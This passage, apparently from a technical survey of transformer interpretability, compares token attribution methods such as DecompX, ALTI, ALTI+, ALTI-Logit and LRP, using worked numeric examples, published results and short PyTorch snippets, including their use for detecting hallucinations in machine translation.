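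Oh and Schuler handle this by subtracting a token's contribution from every logit, recomputing the probabilities, and measuring how far the log probability of the actual next word falls. Suppose a classifier has logits of 2 and 0 for negative and positive, and "terrible" contributed 2.5 and −0.5. The model gives the negative class a probability of 88%. Removing the contribution of "terrible" changes the logits to −0.5 and 0.5 and lowers that probability to 27%. Oh and Schuler compared this measure with attention weights and gradient lengths in a version of OPT, a text generator, with about 125 million parameters. On two collections of mostly news text, they found only weak correlations with either, which suggests that the measure is different but not necessarily more faithful.

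Keeping vectors also makes it possible to explain numbers inside the model. *DePass* gives an example with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that finds directions in a model's vectors that seem to stand for particular topics. In a sentence about climate change and urban planning, a direction labelled "climate change and its associated impacts" had a value of 15.7 at the word "change". The part from "climate" contributed 16.5 and the part from "change" itself only 0.6, while negative contributions from elsewhere lowered the total. This breakdown depends on which direction one reads, so a method that keeps only scores can't produce it.

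*DePass* also tested whether this is useful. It gave models a false statement before a factual question and trained linear classifiers to detect untruthfulness from the models' internal vectors. An existing method, TACS, masks the tokens whose own vectors look untruthful. *DePass* instead traced those vectors back to the input tokens that contributed most to them, and masked as many of these tokens as TACS masked. For Llama-2-7b-chat on one set of questions, the false statement cut accuracy from 57.5% to 10.2%. TACS raised it to 25.7%, and tracing raised it to 43.1%. Tracing did better than TACS in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were both Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers.

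### Many splits add up to the same output

Completeness is a useful check on an implementation but a weak test of an explanation. It requires only that the scores sum to the logit, so one could add 5 to one token's score and subtract 5 from another's, or even give the whole logit to the first token, and still satisfy it. The rule DecompX follows at each step distinguishes it from other complete methods, and several reasonable rules exist for the activation function.

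The neuron that receives 3 from A and −2 from B shows how far they differ. Its output is 0.84 in every row.

| Rule | A | B | Left unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin (DecompX) | 2.52 | −1.68 | 0 |
| Tangent line (Oh and Schuler) | 3.25 | −2.17 | −0.24 |
| Softmax shares (*DePass*) | 0.836 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Average effect over both orders of adding the tokens | 1.94 | −1.10 | 0 |

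Oh and Schuler use the tangent at $z$ and put its intercept, −0.24 here, into the same separate term as the biases. Their decomposition is exact, as they say, in the sense that the pieces reproduce the model's output for this input, and so is DecompX's. For ReLU the two rules agree, because the tangent at any point other than zero also passes through the origin.

*DePass* divides a neuron's output among the tokens by applying softmax to their contributions to the neuron's input. Token B gets a small positive share, even though it lowered that input. The last row averages how much each token changes the output when it is added first and when it is added second, which is the idea behind SHAP.

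None of these rows matches the effects of removing each token's part. Removing A's part lowers the neuron's output by 0.89, and removing B's raises it by 2.15. These effects are easy to interpret, but they don't add up to the neuron's output of 0.84. When tokens interact through a curve, their shares generally can't both add up to the output and equal the effects of removing each token.

*DePass* shows experimentally that the choice of rule can matter a great deal. It compares softmax with two linear rules on factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by", using Llama-2-7b-chat. The first linear rule splits each neuron's activation in proportion to the tokens' contributions, and appears to be essentially DecompX's rule. The second subtracts the smallest contribution from all of them and then divides by the total. The figures are the relative change in the probability of the correct answer,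 in per cent.

| Rule | Top 10% of tokens masked (higher is better) | Only the top 50% kept (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.8 | 81.6 |
| Subtract the smallest, then divide | 64.8 | 87.7 |
| Proportional | 59.4 | 92.3 |

All three rules distribute the neuron's whole output, so completeness can't explain the gap. The gap may arise because proportional shares produce large positive and negative parts that mostly cancel, while softmax favours the largest contribution. But the result doesn't show that softmax would improve DecompX on BERT. It comes from one model and one dataset, and Llama-2's feed-forward network has a different design from BERT's. *DePass* also describes the softmax rule as heuristic.

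Softmax has its own drawback: when a word consists of several tokens, their scores can add up to a different total from the score for the whole word. In one prompt, *DePass* gave the two pieces of "Catalonia" scores of 6.16 and 1.27, a total of 7.43, but the word scored 6.38 when treated as a single unit from the start. The three pieces of the surname "Darrieux" totalled 6.05, compared with 4.12 for the whole name.

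With one slope per neuron and no bias sharing, a word's score is exactly the sum of its pieces' scores. This isn't true with AbsDot, because if one piece has a dot product of 2 with the bias and another has −2, each gets a share of the bias when treated separately, but combined they have a dot product of zero and get none.

### What frozen coefficients hide

Like ALTI, DecompX treats attention weights as fixed, so it gives tokens no credit for influencing where the model attends. In "the key to the cabinets", the word "to" helps mark "cabinets" as part of a phrase about the key. If the model uses "to" mainly to direct attention towards "key", DecompX credits "key" and gives "to" little or no credit, even if the model would get the following verb wrong without "to".

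*DePass* counts freezing as an advantage because it eliminates "second-order effects" and makes the parts add up exactly. But freezing removes these effects only from the explanation, not from the model, so an erasure test will still detect them.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) instead treats both attention heads and feed-forward networks as components that use scores to select among values and then add up the selected values. In an attention head, the values come from other positions. In a feed-forward network, they are fixed columns of a matrix, one per neuron. Because these columns are fixed, credit for a neuron can go only to whatever produced its score. The method also traces credit through the selection scores in attention, which is impossible when attention weights are frozen.

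If a token helps activate a neuron, DecompX gives it a share of the neuron's output. But a token gets no share of what an attention head copies from a position for helping the head select that position. This difference is defensible because values are linear in the tokens' parts and softmax is not, but it comes from what is easy to split rather than from how the model works.

A related problem arises when tokens' contributions to a neuron cancel. Suppose token A contributes 3 and token B contributes −3, so the neuron's input is exactly zero. The code computes the slope by dividing the neuron's output by the sum of its input and a tiny constant. Here the slope is zero, so both tokens' shares become zero. But GELU's slope approaches one half near zero, which would leave shares of 1.5 and −1.5. Both pairs of shares add up to zero, so a completeness check would not reveal the difference.

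Inputs of exactly zero must be rare, but a similar problem affects every neuron that one token switches off. If A sends 3 and B sends −5, GELU's output is −0.05, and DecompX assigns 0.07 to A and −0.11 to B. Without B, the output would have been 3.00. B's score is tiny even though it prevented a large output, because the slope is calculated from the neuron's actual output, which is close to zero. Words such as "not" could suppress a neuron's response to the words that follow. If so, DecompX will underrate them unless they also affect the output in other ways.

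### Removing one component at a time

The DecompX settings let a user switch off the classification head, the feed-forward networks and the biases, or replace vector propagation with rollout. With a toy example, we can compute exactly what goes wrong in most of these cases.

This example reuses the vector (3, 1) and the same neuron, with no biases or normalisation. The neuron adds its output to the second coordinate, which the head uses as the logit. After the feed-forward network, A's part is (3, 2.52), B's part is (0, −0.68), and the logit is 1.84.

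| What the method includes | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.52 | −0.68 |
| No feed-forward network | 0 | 1 |
| No head, so vector lengths instead | 3.92 | 0.68 |
| ALTI's scores instead of vectors | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Leaving out the feed-forward network reverses the ranking. B supplied the second coordinate directly, but it also inhibited the neuron that A activated, and that inhibition had the stronger effect. The parts also no longer add up to the logit. In a real BERT, the omitted feed-forward output would still affect the parts through the next normalisation, as in GlobEnc.

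Scoring tokens by vector length instead of applying the head keeps them in the same order in this example, but it turns B's negative contribution into a positive score. The order would change if the head gave the first coordinate a weight of zero and some third coordinate a large weight, because length depends on every coordinate, whether or not the head uses it.

Replacing vector propagation with rollout also means giving up signed scores for each class. Rollout passes on only scalars, so there are no vectors to put through the classification head, and the DecompX code raises an error if a user requests both rollout and the head.

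If the biases are dropped, the tokens' parts no longer add up to the neuron's output, because the slopes still come from its full input, bias included. If A sends 3, B sends −2.5 and the bias adds 0.5, the input is 1 and the slope is 0.84. Without the bias, the tokens' parts are 2.52 and −2.10, which total 0.42, half of the neuron's output. The ranking of A and B stays the same at this neuron. A ranking can change only if sharing out the bias would have given one token enough extra credit to rank above another. For ranking tokens, biases are therefore probably the safest of these components to leave out, while leaving out the feed-forward network or the vectors can credit the wrong token.

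## How was ALTI extended to translation and text generation?

The original ALTI explains only models like BERT, which read a text once and give one answer. Translation models and text generators produce their output one token at a time, and each new token depends partly on the tokens already produced. ALTI+ extends ALTI to translation models, and the later ALTI-Logit extends it to text generators. ALTI-Logit also fixes a weakness of ALTI, whose scores are the same whichever output one wants to explain.

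### Separate shares for the source and the prefix

Many translation models have two stacks of layers. An encoder processes the source sentence, much as BERT would, and a decoder generates the translation. Each decoder layer has a self-attention block, which attends to the target prefix (the part of the translation generated so far), followed by a cross-attention block, which attends to the encoder's output vectors.

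Self-attention splits as in ordinary ALTI, but cross-attention needs a change. If $e_j$ is the encoder's output at source position $j$, and $y^s_t$ is the vector that the self-attention block has just produced, the cross-attention block computes

$$y_t = \mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_j F_t(e_j) + b + y^s_t\Big).$$

In ordinary ALTI, the residual vector belongs to one of the positions that attention draws on. In cross-attention, the residual comes from the decoder while attention draws on the encoder, so Ferrando and colleagues treat it as a separate part. ALTI's closeness score then gives a share to each source position and to the residual, and the shares add up to one. ALTI+ divides the residual's share among the prefix tokens in the proportions found for the self-attention block.

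Suppose a model is translating "der Schlüssel" and has written "the". In one layer's cross-attention block, "der" contributes 0.1, "Schlüssel" 0.5 and the residual, which carries the self-attention output, 0.4. If a quarter of that output came from the start marker and three quarters from "the", the residual's 0.4 is split into 0.1 for the start marker and 0.3 for "the".

The encoder's outputs are themselves mixtures, so ALTI+ multiplies the cross-attention shares by the encoder's full ALTI matrix, $C^{\text{enc}}$. The vectors at prefix positions are mixtures too, because earlier decoder layers have already added source information to them. If $X^l$ holds layer $l$'s shares for the encoder outputs and $P^l$ its shares for the prefix positions, the source shares after that layer are

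$$S^l = X^l C^{\text{enc}} + P^l S^{l-1}, \qquad S^0 = 0.$$

The prefix tokens' shares are the product $P^L \cdots P^1$. For each token the model generates, the source and prefix shares add up to one, so ALTI+ can measure what fraction of a prediction came from the source.

That fraction depends on the number of layers. If every layer took 20% from the source, the total source share would be 74% in a six-layer decoder and 93% in a twelve-layer one. It therefore makes more sense to compare the source shares of two sentences in one model than to compare those of two models.

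### What the shares show

Ferrando and colleagues applied ALTI+ to a six-layer German–English model and to M2M, a twelve-layer model that translates between 100 languages. On 1,000 German–English sentences, 41% of an encoder output in the smaller model came from the token at the same position. In M2M, that share was above 47%, despite the model's greater depth. Earlier work on a different encoder had estimated the share at about 10%.

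They also studied the source's end-of-sentence token, which receives large attention weights but has near-zero value vectors. In nearly every layer, its attention weight correlated strongly with the residual's share. They concluded that the decoder attends to this token when it doesn't need the source, for example to finish a word it has already begun. The correlation follows partly from arithmetic, because attention weight on a near-zero vector can't go to other source tokens, so the residual's share must rise. But the same arithmetic explains how attending to this token could let the decoder skip the source.

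In individual translations, tokens can depend on the prefix in ways that look sensible. In one Spanish–English sentence, "Williams" depended on "Mr." and "into" depended on "introducing". A correct token can therefore have a low source share.

The source share was much lower when M2M translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the other direction. The paper hypothesizes that a prefix in a language with little training data disturbs the model and makes it use the source less.

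### Catching translations that ignore the source

A translation model sometimes hallucinates, writing a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. If the model has ignored the source, the source share should be low. Ferrando and colleagues first checked this with artificial hallucinations. They inserted an "unknown" token into the prefix and kept translations whose BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference, fell from at least 20 to at most 3. The source share dropped, as expected. But the inserted token was part of the prefix and might have drawn some of the share, so naturally occurring hallucinations are a better test.

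*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) ran that test on 3,415 German–English translations annotated by professionals. The set contains 323 hallucinations and 1,044 less serious errors. An earlier group had picked them from 1.8 million translations because at least one of ten methods had marked them as suspicious, so hallucinations are far more common in this set than in ordinary use.

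Each translation's score is the sum of the source tokens' shares for a target token, averaged over all target tokens. The paper compares this score with the best earlier detector, the model's own log probability for the translation, averaged over tokens. The other methods in the table use external models. COMET-QE estimates translation quality, LASER and LaBSE measure how similar two sentences are in meaning across languages, and XNLI estimates whether each sentence implies the other.

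AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't a hallucination, so guessing gives 50%. Precision is the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is loose enough to catch 90% of all hallucinations. "Fully detached" hallucinations have no basis in the source.

| Detector | All: AUC | All: precision | Fully detached: AUC | Fully detached: precision |
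|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |
| ALTI+ source share | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| XNLI | 90.9 | 24.1 | 98.7 | 60.4 |
| Log probability | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| LASER | 79.4 | 14.4 | 91.2 | 20.8 |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 14.2 | 66.1 | 6.0 |

For the worst hallucinations, the source share had more than twice the precision of log probability and nearly matched LaBSE without using an external model. For hallucinations in general, its precision was 12.5%, barely better than the 9.5% from flagging every translation. Dale and colleagues suspect that this is due to averaging, because the parts of a translation that are grounded in the source can hide an invented phrase. Translations with less serious errors had about the same source shares as correct ones, which makes sense because a model can mistranslate the source while still relying on it.

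The source share can also help repair translations. Dale and colleagues generated alternative translations by leaving on dropout (the random switching-off of neurons, normally used only in training) and kept the one with the highest source share. They also tried choosing by COMET-QE and by LaBSE. Annotators judged the results for 200 sentences, just over half of which had originally produced hallucinations. All three methods cut hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3. The percentage of correct translations rose from 20% to 49% with the source share, 54% with COMET-QE and 56% with LaBSE.

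Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) also built a hallucination detector from the relative contributions of tokens. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, they report that it beat strong external classifiers on English–Chinese and German–English.

The advantage over log probability did not hold in a broader test. For *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) had professionals annotate translations from one multilingual model, NLLB-200, in 18 directions, including to and from Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. Averaged over directions, log probability detected hallucinated sentences more reliably than the ALTI+ source share. BLASER-QE, a quality estimator built on multilingual sentence vectors, was the best overall. Most other external methods did badly on the languages with little data, where the translation model's own signals worked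 better.

A few English–Spanish examples show why a single threshold on the source share fails. The model translated a date and time as a sentence about a social security bill, and the source share was only 0.23. But the share was 0.58 when the model translated "Bye," as "Hasta luego, amigo", which adds an invented "amigo", and it was also 0.58 for a correct translation of "Jeez".

Token contributions did better at finding the individual words the model had invented, where they beat log probability, and combining the two worked better still. Running the calculation in reverse, to measure how much each source token contributed to the translation, gave the best detector of omissions. The same data also support the case against attention weights, since a detector based on unusual attention patterns, which had worked well on the German–English set, was close to chance for hallucinations.

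Recent work has tended to use external detectors. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) used BLASER-QE both to choose training examples and to measure the resulting 96% reduction in hallucinations. Using one detector for both could inflate the result, so the paper also counted repeated phrases. By that measure, hallucinations fell from 0.81% to 0.06%. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) looked for hallucinations by comparing sentence vectors of translations and references.

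One reason for the shift is that some evaluation systems can't access the translation model's internals. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) credits ALTI+ as an inspiration for its detector of material that large language models add to translations. But its commercial evaluation system lacks that access, so it uses a separate word aligner and flags any run of two or more target words that match nothing in the source. *OTTAWA* (2024) had already proposed a word aligner for finding hallucinations and omissions, with ALTI among its baselines.

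Additions by large language models can also be very small. In one case, a model translated "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" into Dutch as North Korea's program. On 197 English–Italian segments with 22 such additions, the aligner found 77% of them, but only 22% of its alarms were correct. Vasileva and Sim also found that LaBSE, the detector that had beaten ALTI+ in 2022, was inadequate for additions this small.

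Another option is to train a detector, as *Fact over Fiction* (2026) did for Sinhala–English. Its detector reached an AUC of 0.972, compared with 0.880 for log probability and 0.882 for LaBSE. Its performance fell to about chance when the source was removed or replaced, so it does check the translation against the source. But at least some of the errors in its data are synthetic, and the 18-direction study warned that results on artificial hallucinations may not carry over to natural ones.

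### Splitting the logit along the residual stream

ALTI+ stops at the decoder's last vector and doesn't consider which word the model then chooses. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, start from the chosen word instead. Their method, ALTI-Logit, applies to text generators that normalise before each block, as GPT-2 does. In these models, each block adds its output to the vector at its position, and no later normalisation rescales the running total before the end of the last layer. People often call this running total the residual stream. At the position $t$ from which the model predicts, the final vector is therefore

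$$x_t^L = x_t^0 + \sum_l a_t^l + \sum_l o_t^l,$$

where $x_t^0$ is the initial vector, $a_t^l$ is the output of layer $l$'s attention block and $o_t^l$ is the output of its feed-forward network. Multiplying by $U_w$, the column of the unembedding matrix for word $w$, gives the word's logit. Each term in the sum can be multiplied by $U_w$ separately, which shows how much each block raised or lowered the logit. GPT-2 also normalises the final vector before this multiplication. The equations leave that out, but with a frozen standard deviation it is one more linear step.

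The attention outputs split by position, as in ALTI. The part from position $j$ adds $T_{t,j}^l(x_j^{l-1}) \cdot U_w$ to the logit. By then the vector at position $j$ is a mixture of input tokens, so ALTI-Logit divides this amount among them using ALTI's matrices for the layers below, $M^{l-1} = C^{l-1} \cdots C^1$. Input token $s$ gets

$$A_s(w) = \sum_l \sum_j M^{l-1}_{js}\; T_{t,j}^l(x_j^{l-1}) \cdot U_w.$$

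In the paper's example, a model is about to generate "time". In one layer, the vector at the second position adds 10 to the logit for "time", and the vector at the third adds 4. The token "upon" makes up half of the second vector and a quarter of the third, so it contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 to the logit through that layer.

Leaving bias terms aside, the whole logit is

$$\text{logit}_w = x_t^0 \cdot U_w + \sum_s A_s(w) + \sum_l o_t^l \cdot U_w.$$

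The first term comes from the last input token alone. The second is the part that ALTI-Logit traces to the input tokens, and the third is what the feed-forward networks add at the prediction position.

ALTI-Logit lies between ALTI and DecompX. It uses full vectors to measure what each position in each layer adds to the logit, but only ALTI's scalar shares to trace that contribution back to the input tokens. Its scores can be negative, unlike ALTI's, but every token mixed into a vector gets the same sign from that vector. Suppose the vector at one position adds 4 to the logit because "key" contributed 6 and "cabinets" contributed −2. If ALTI gives them equal shares, each gets 2, and the scores no longer show that "cabinets" lowered the logit. DecompX would keep the 6 and the −2 separate.

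Applying the logit step to cross-attention in translation models clearly improved results on the word-alignment test described earlier. Scoring each source position by what it adds to the logit of the reference word lowered the error rate from 38.8% to 26.0% in the German–English model, and from 36.4% to 27.3% in M2M. Attention weights had an error rate of 96.4% in M2M. These figures are for the best layer of each model, and they measure plausibility, meaning agreement with human alignments. Still, a position's contribution to a particular word is a more sensible guide to which words translate each other than its closeness to the block's output.

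### What stops at the feed-forward networks

Arras and colleagues say that ALTI-Logit truncates the flow of contributions at the feed-forward networks. It leaves each network's output at its own position and doesn't trace it back to the input tokens that caused it, so the third term of the sum isn't attributed to any input token.

This can leave out much of an important token's contribution. Suppose that in "the key to the cabinets", the last position receives, through attention, the information that "key" is singular. This information directly adds 2 to the logit of "is". A neuron in the next feed-forward network responds to it and adds another 3. ALTI-Logit credits "key" with only the 2, although the logit would be 5 lower without "key". DecompX would trace the neuron's 3 back to the tokens that activated it.

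Ferrando and colleagues found such neurons in the feed-forward networks. In two agreement datasets, one neuron's output consistently favoured singular verbs when the subject was singular. Others favoured singular nouns after "this" or "that" and plural nouns after "these" or "those". This suggests that the untraced term contains some of the grammar that the token scores are supposed to explain.

Feed-forward networks at earlier positions cause a further loss, since ALTI's matrices ignore how these networks change the proportions in each vector.

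### Why this word and not that one

Subtracting one class's scores from another's shows why a classifier preferred one class, and the same works for words. Yin and Neubig proposed such contrastive explanations in 2022, to explain why a model preferred a word $w$ to some alternative $f$. For ALTI-Logit, this takes one subtraction:

$$A_s(w) - A_s(f).$$

This gives the same result as using $U_w - U_f$ in place of $U_w$ from the start. The scores explain the difference between the two words' logits, which has a clear meaning because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Explaining "is" against a different alternative, such as "was", could give quite different scores.

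Ferrando and colleagues took pairs of this kind from grammar, using sentences such as "A report about the Impressionists has", with "have" as the alternative. They checked whether each method ranked the deciding word ("report") first. The score is the average of 1 divided by that word's rank, so a score of 1 means the word always came first. These results are for GPT-2 Small. "Logit" is the same method without ALTI's matrices, so it treats each vector as if it still represented only its own token.

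| Evidence the model needs | Average distance in tokens | Gradient length | Erasure | Logit | ALTI-Logit | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name that decides "herself" or "himself" | 3.2 | 0.793 | 0.959 | 0.827 | 0.964 | 0.699 |
| Determiner, with an adjective before the noun | 2.1 | 0.263 | 0.610 | 0.951 | 0.807 | 0.397 |
| Subject, with a misleading noun before the verb | 3.9 | 0.617 | 0.557 | 0.802 | 0.949 | 0.488 |
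| Subject far from the verb | 16.4 | 0.433 | 0.371 | 0.454 | 0.566 | 0.249 |
| "Even", which rules out "ever" | 3.2 | 0.785 | 0.663 | 0.445 | 0.417 | 0.599 |

The paper's claim that its methods "consistently" align better than the gradient and erasure baselines is too strong. ALTI-Logit did worse than random on the sentences with "even", and gradient length did much better. For subject–verb agreement, though, ALTI-Logit was clearly the best, and its lead over Logit shows that tracing mixed vectors back to their sources helps there. The tracing hurt for determiners, which stand close to the noun. Perhaps the vector at the determiner still mostly represents the determiner, and ALTI's matrices assign too much of its contribution to other tokens.

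This test also measures plausibility, because the word that should decide the verb grammatically may not be the word GPT-2 relied on. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two sets of sentences because many had subjects like "many people", where the model could take the grammatical number from either word. They also report that the deciding words contributed less when GPT-2 XL preferred the ungrammatical option. Part of this result follows from the method, because these contributions are terms in the difference that determines which option the model prefers.

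### Llama, but not BERT

ALTI-Logit needs a second forward pass written for each architecture, and the original version covered only GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM. In 2025, Arras and colleagues extended it to the Llama family to compare ALTI-Logit with LRP. They had to match each attention head with the right values, because several heads in Llama share one set of keys and values. They also had to adapt the code to Llama's normalisation, which rescales vectors without subtracting their mean and so makes the decomposition slightly simpler.

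They left BERT out because supporting it would have required a substantial redesign. BERT normalises after each residual connection, so every later block rescales everything that earlier blocks added, and the final vector is not a plain sum of block outputs. BERT also uses the words on both sides to predict a masked word, but the existing code only handles models in which each position draws on itself and earlier positions. Neither obstacle seems fundamental, since DecompX already passes the decomposed parts through BERT's normalisations by freezing their scales.

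## Can one backward pass give the same scores?

DecompX carries every token's contribution forward through the whole model, but often we want to explain only one output number, such as the logit for "is". Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from that number and divides it among the model's internal values, layer by layer, back to the input tokens. This takes one ordinary forward pass and one backward pass. If LRP freezes the same quantities as DecompX, and DecompX leaves out the biases, the two methods should give the same scores for that number.

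### Dividing the logit backward

LRP began in 2015 as a way to explain image classifiers. It gives every number inside the network a relevance, meaning its share of the logit. The relevances in each layer must add up to the logit. This conservation principle is stricter than completeness, which concerns only the scores of the input tokens.

A linear layer computes each output as $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$. LRP divides the relevance $R_j$ of that output in proportion to what each input contributed to it:

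$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

If an output has a relevance of 10 and its inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive 7.5 and 2.5. The stabiliser $\varepsilon$, a tiny positive number, prevents division by zero. The bias $b_j$ is part of $z_j$, so it also absorbs some relevance.

An activation function turns one number into one number, so its output's relevance doesn't have to be divided among several inputs. The identity rule assigns all of that relevance to the input.

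### Attention and normalisation

These two rules were enough for simple networks, but transformers also multiply and divide numbers that all depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows what happens if one uses gradient times input anyway.

Attention multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the tokens. For a product $ab$, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $b$, so gradient times input assigns $ab$ to $a$. It also assigns $ab$ to $b$, so the total is $2ab$. In an attention head, the size of the error depends on how the attention scores vary together with the token vectors, so some heads get too much credit and others too little.

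Normalisation has the opposite problem. Doubling a vector also doubles its standard deviation, so the normalised vector stays almost the same. The gradient times input therefore sums to almost zero across the vector's entries, however much relevance arrived from above. The sum isn't exactly zero because the normalisation formula has a small constant in its denominator. With a typical constant of $10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, about a millionth of the relevance remains.

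Ali and colleagues fix both problems by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants while computing the explanation. Both steps then become linear, so the rule for linear layers applies. ALTI's split and DecompX make the same simplification.

With the new rules, the sum of the scores closely followed the model's output for both a sentiment classifier of film reviews and a classifier of handwritten digits, apart from small gaps that were probably due to biases. With plain gradient times input, the sums for the digit model were almost anticorrelated with the output.

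Most of the practical benefit came from freezing the standard deviation in normalisation. One test on SST-2 restored words to a blank sentence in order of relevance and measured how quickly the model became confident in the correct class. Gradient times input scored 0.847. Freezing only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, freezing only the standard deviation raised it to 0.907, and freezing both raised it to 0.908.

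This version of LRP still used the ordinary gradient at activation functions. According to Arras and colleagues, nobody applied LRP to a complete transformer, with the identity rule in the feed-forward networks, until 2023.

### Why the scores should match DecompX's

The link between LRP and DecompX follows from their definitions. It is a derivation, not an experimental result.

Let $x_k$ be token $k$'s vector at the start of the first layer. Once we freeze the attention weights, standard deviations and activation slopes at their values for this input, every step is a matrix multiplication, sometimes with a bias added. A logit $y$ is then a linear function of the tokens' vectors:

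$$y = \sum_k g_k \cdot x_k + c.$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient of the frozen model's logit with respect to $x_k$, and $c$ is everything the biases contribute. Without biases, DecompX applies the frozen matrices to $x_k$ one after another and ends with the number $g_k \cdot x_k$. A backward pass multiplies the same matrices starting from the output, which gives $g_k$, and we then take the dot product with $x_k$. Both methods give the same result because matrix multiplication is associative.

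It remains to show that LRP computes this gradient times input. At the logit, the relevance is the logit itself and the gradient is 1, so relevance equals value times gradient. Suppose this also holds at the output of some linear layer, so that $R_j = z_j g_j$. With the stabiliser set to zero, the rule for linear layers gives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, z_j g_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} g_j = a_i g_i,$$

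which is value times gradient again, one step further back. At an activation function $f$, the identity rule gives the input $z$ the relevance of the output, $f(z)\,g$, where $g$ is now the gradient at the output. We can rewrite this as

$$f(z)\, g = z \cdot \frac{f(z)}{z}\, g.$$

So the identity rule is equivalent to using a slope of $f(z)/z$ in the backward pass, which is also the slope of DecompX's line through the origin. DecompX uses this single slope so that the parts add up to $f(z)$, and LRP uses the identity rule to avoid losing relevance.

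Arras and colleagues prove the LRP half of this argument rule by rule. *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*, from the documentation of the LRP library LXT, derives the same slope for a feed-forward network. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses LRP on forecasting models, makes the weaker claim that the gradient version matches LRP up to a rescaling of each layer.

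We can check this with the neuron from the DecompX examples. Token A contributes 3 and token B contributes −2, so the neuron's input is 1 and its GELU output is 0.841. If the next layer multiplies this by 2, the final output is 1.683.

DecompX works forward, multiplying 3 and −2 by the slope 0.841 and then by 2, which gives 5.05 and −3.37. LRP gets the same scores by working backward from 1.683. It passes this value through the activation function unchanged, then divides it in the proportions 3/1 and −2/1. Replacing the slope 0.841 with the ordinary gradient of GELU at 1, which is 1.083, would change both scores.

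| Slope used at the neuron | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, 0.841 | 5.05 | −3.37 | 1.68 |
| Ordinary gradient, 1.083 | 6.50 | −4.33 | 2.17 |

Only the frozen slope gives scores that add up to the output.

### Where the match breaks down

The scores match only if DecompX leaves out the biases. Suppose A contributes 3, B contributes −2.5 and a bias adds 0.5, so that the neuron's input is again 1. LRP gives 5.05 to A and −4.21 to B, and the remaining 0.84 goes to the bias. DecompX without biases gives the tokens the same scores. By default, DecompX uses the AbsDot rule to split the bias between the tokens, with 6/11 going to A and 5/11 to B, so the scores become 5.51 and −3.82.

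A gradient can't reproduce these scores in general, because AbsDot divides the bias among tokens by comparing it with each token's part at that point in the model, and a backward pass never computes those parts. Even with every slope frozen, changing B's vector would change how much of the bias A receives.

Sharing the biases equally would still be easy. The model stays linear in that case, so every token receives the same fraction of $c$, which is the logit minus the sum of the bias-free scores. Equal sharing therefore can't change how the tokens rank. One could also report $c$ separately, as Oh and Schuler do.

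The stabiliser causes a second, usually negligible difference. It absorbs a fraction of about $\varepsilon/|z|$ of the relevance at each output, so it matters only when $z$ is close to zero. Computing LRP through gradients avoids most of the divisions that need a stabiliser.

The software may also differ slightly from the equations. An exact comparison would require removing the first-layer value bias that DecompX's code always keeps, and starting both methods from the same vectors.

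It follows that this form of LRP shares DecompX's blind spots for words that direct attention or switch neurons off.

### Detaching a few tensors

We can compute all this without writing any LRP rules. Libraries such as PyTorch record each calculation in the forward pass so that they can work out gradients afterwards. Calling `detach()` on a tensor, the library's term for an array of numbers, leaves its values alone but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. In outline, the changes to a BERT-style model are:

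```python
# attention: freeze the weights
weights = softmax(scores).detach()

# normalisation: freeze the standard deviation
scale = sqrt(variance(x) + eps).detach()
x_norm = (x - mean(x)) / scale

# activation: freeze the slope of the line through the origin
out = z * (gelu(z) / z).detach()
```

The model's predictions stay the same. To explain a logit, we run an ordinary backward pass from it, multiply each token's vector by its gradient entry by entry, and add up the results:

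```python
logit.backward()
token_scores = (x0 * x0.grad).sum(-1)
```

When an activation's input is exactly zero, the slope is 0/0, so this case needs separate treatment. Arras and colleagues replace the output with a constant, so no relevance passes through. DecompX's slope is also zero there, so the two methods agree.

Ali and colleagues introduced the trick for attention and normalisation. Eberle and colleagues also used it in 2023, in the first work to apply LRP to a complete transformer. Most toolboxes instead replaced every layer's backward step with explicit LRP calculations, so Arras and colleagues built a more compact toolbox, LRPx, that uses the trick. They also describe a useful test for any implementation, which is to set all the model's biases to zero and check that the tokens' scores add up to the logit, apart from rounding.

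A correct implementation can still give odd results on some models. LXT's documentation lists Qwen 3 as experimental because the model's attributions are skewed towards the first token, and it recommends contrastive explanations for GPT-2. It also warns that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

### Giving credit for directing attention

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that attention weights are constants. They argue that treating them as constants makes explanations less faithful and rules out explaining the query and key vectors, which determine where a model attends.

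AttnLRP first divides credit equally between an attention weight and the value it multiplies. One argument for this split comes from Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP. If we start with both factors at zero and restore them one at a time, the product stays at zero until we restore the second. Each factor comes second in one of the two possible orders, so on average each gets half the credit.

The weight's half then has to pass through the softmax. If $s_i$ are the attention weights, $u_i$ the attention scores before the softmax, and $R'_i$ the relevances of the weights, the rule is

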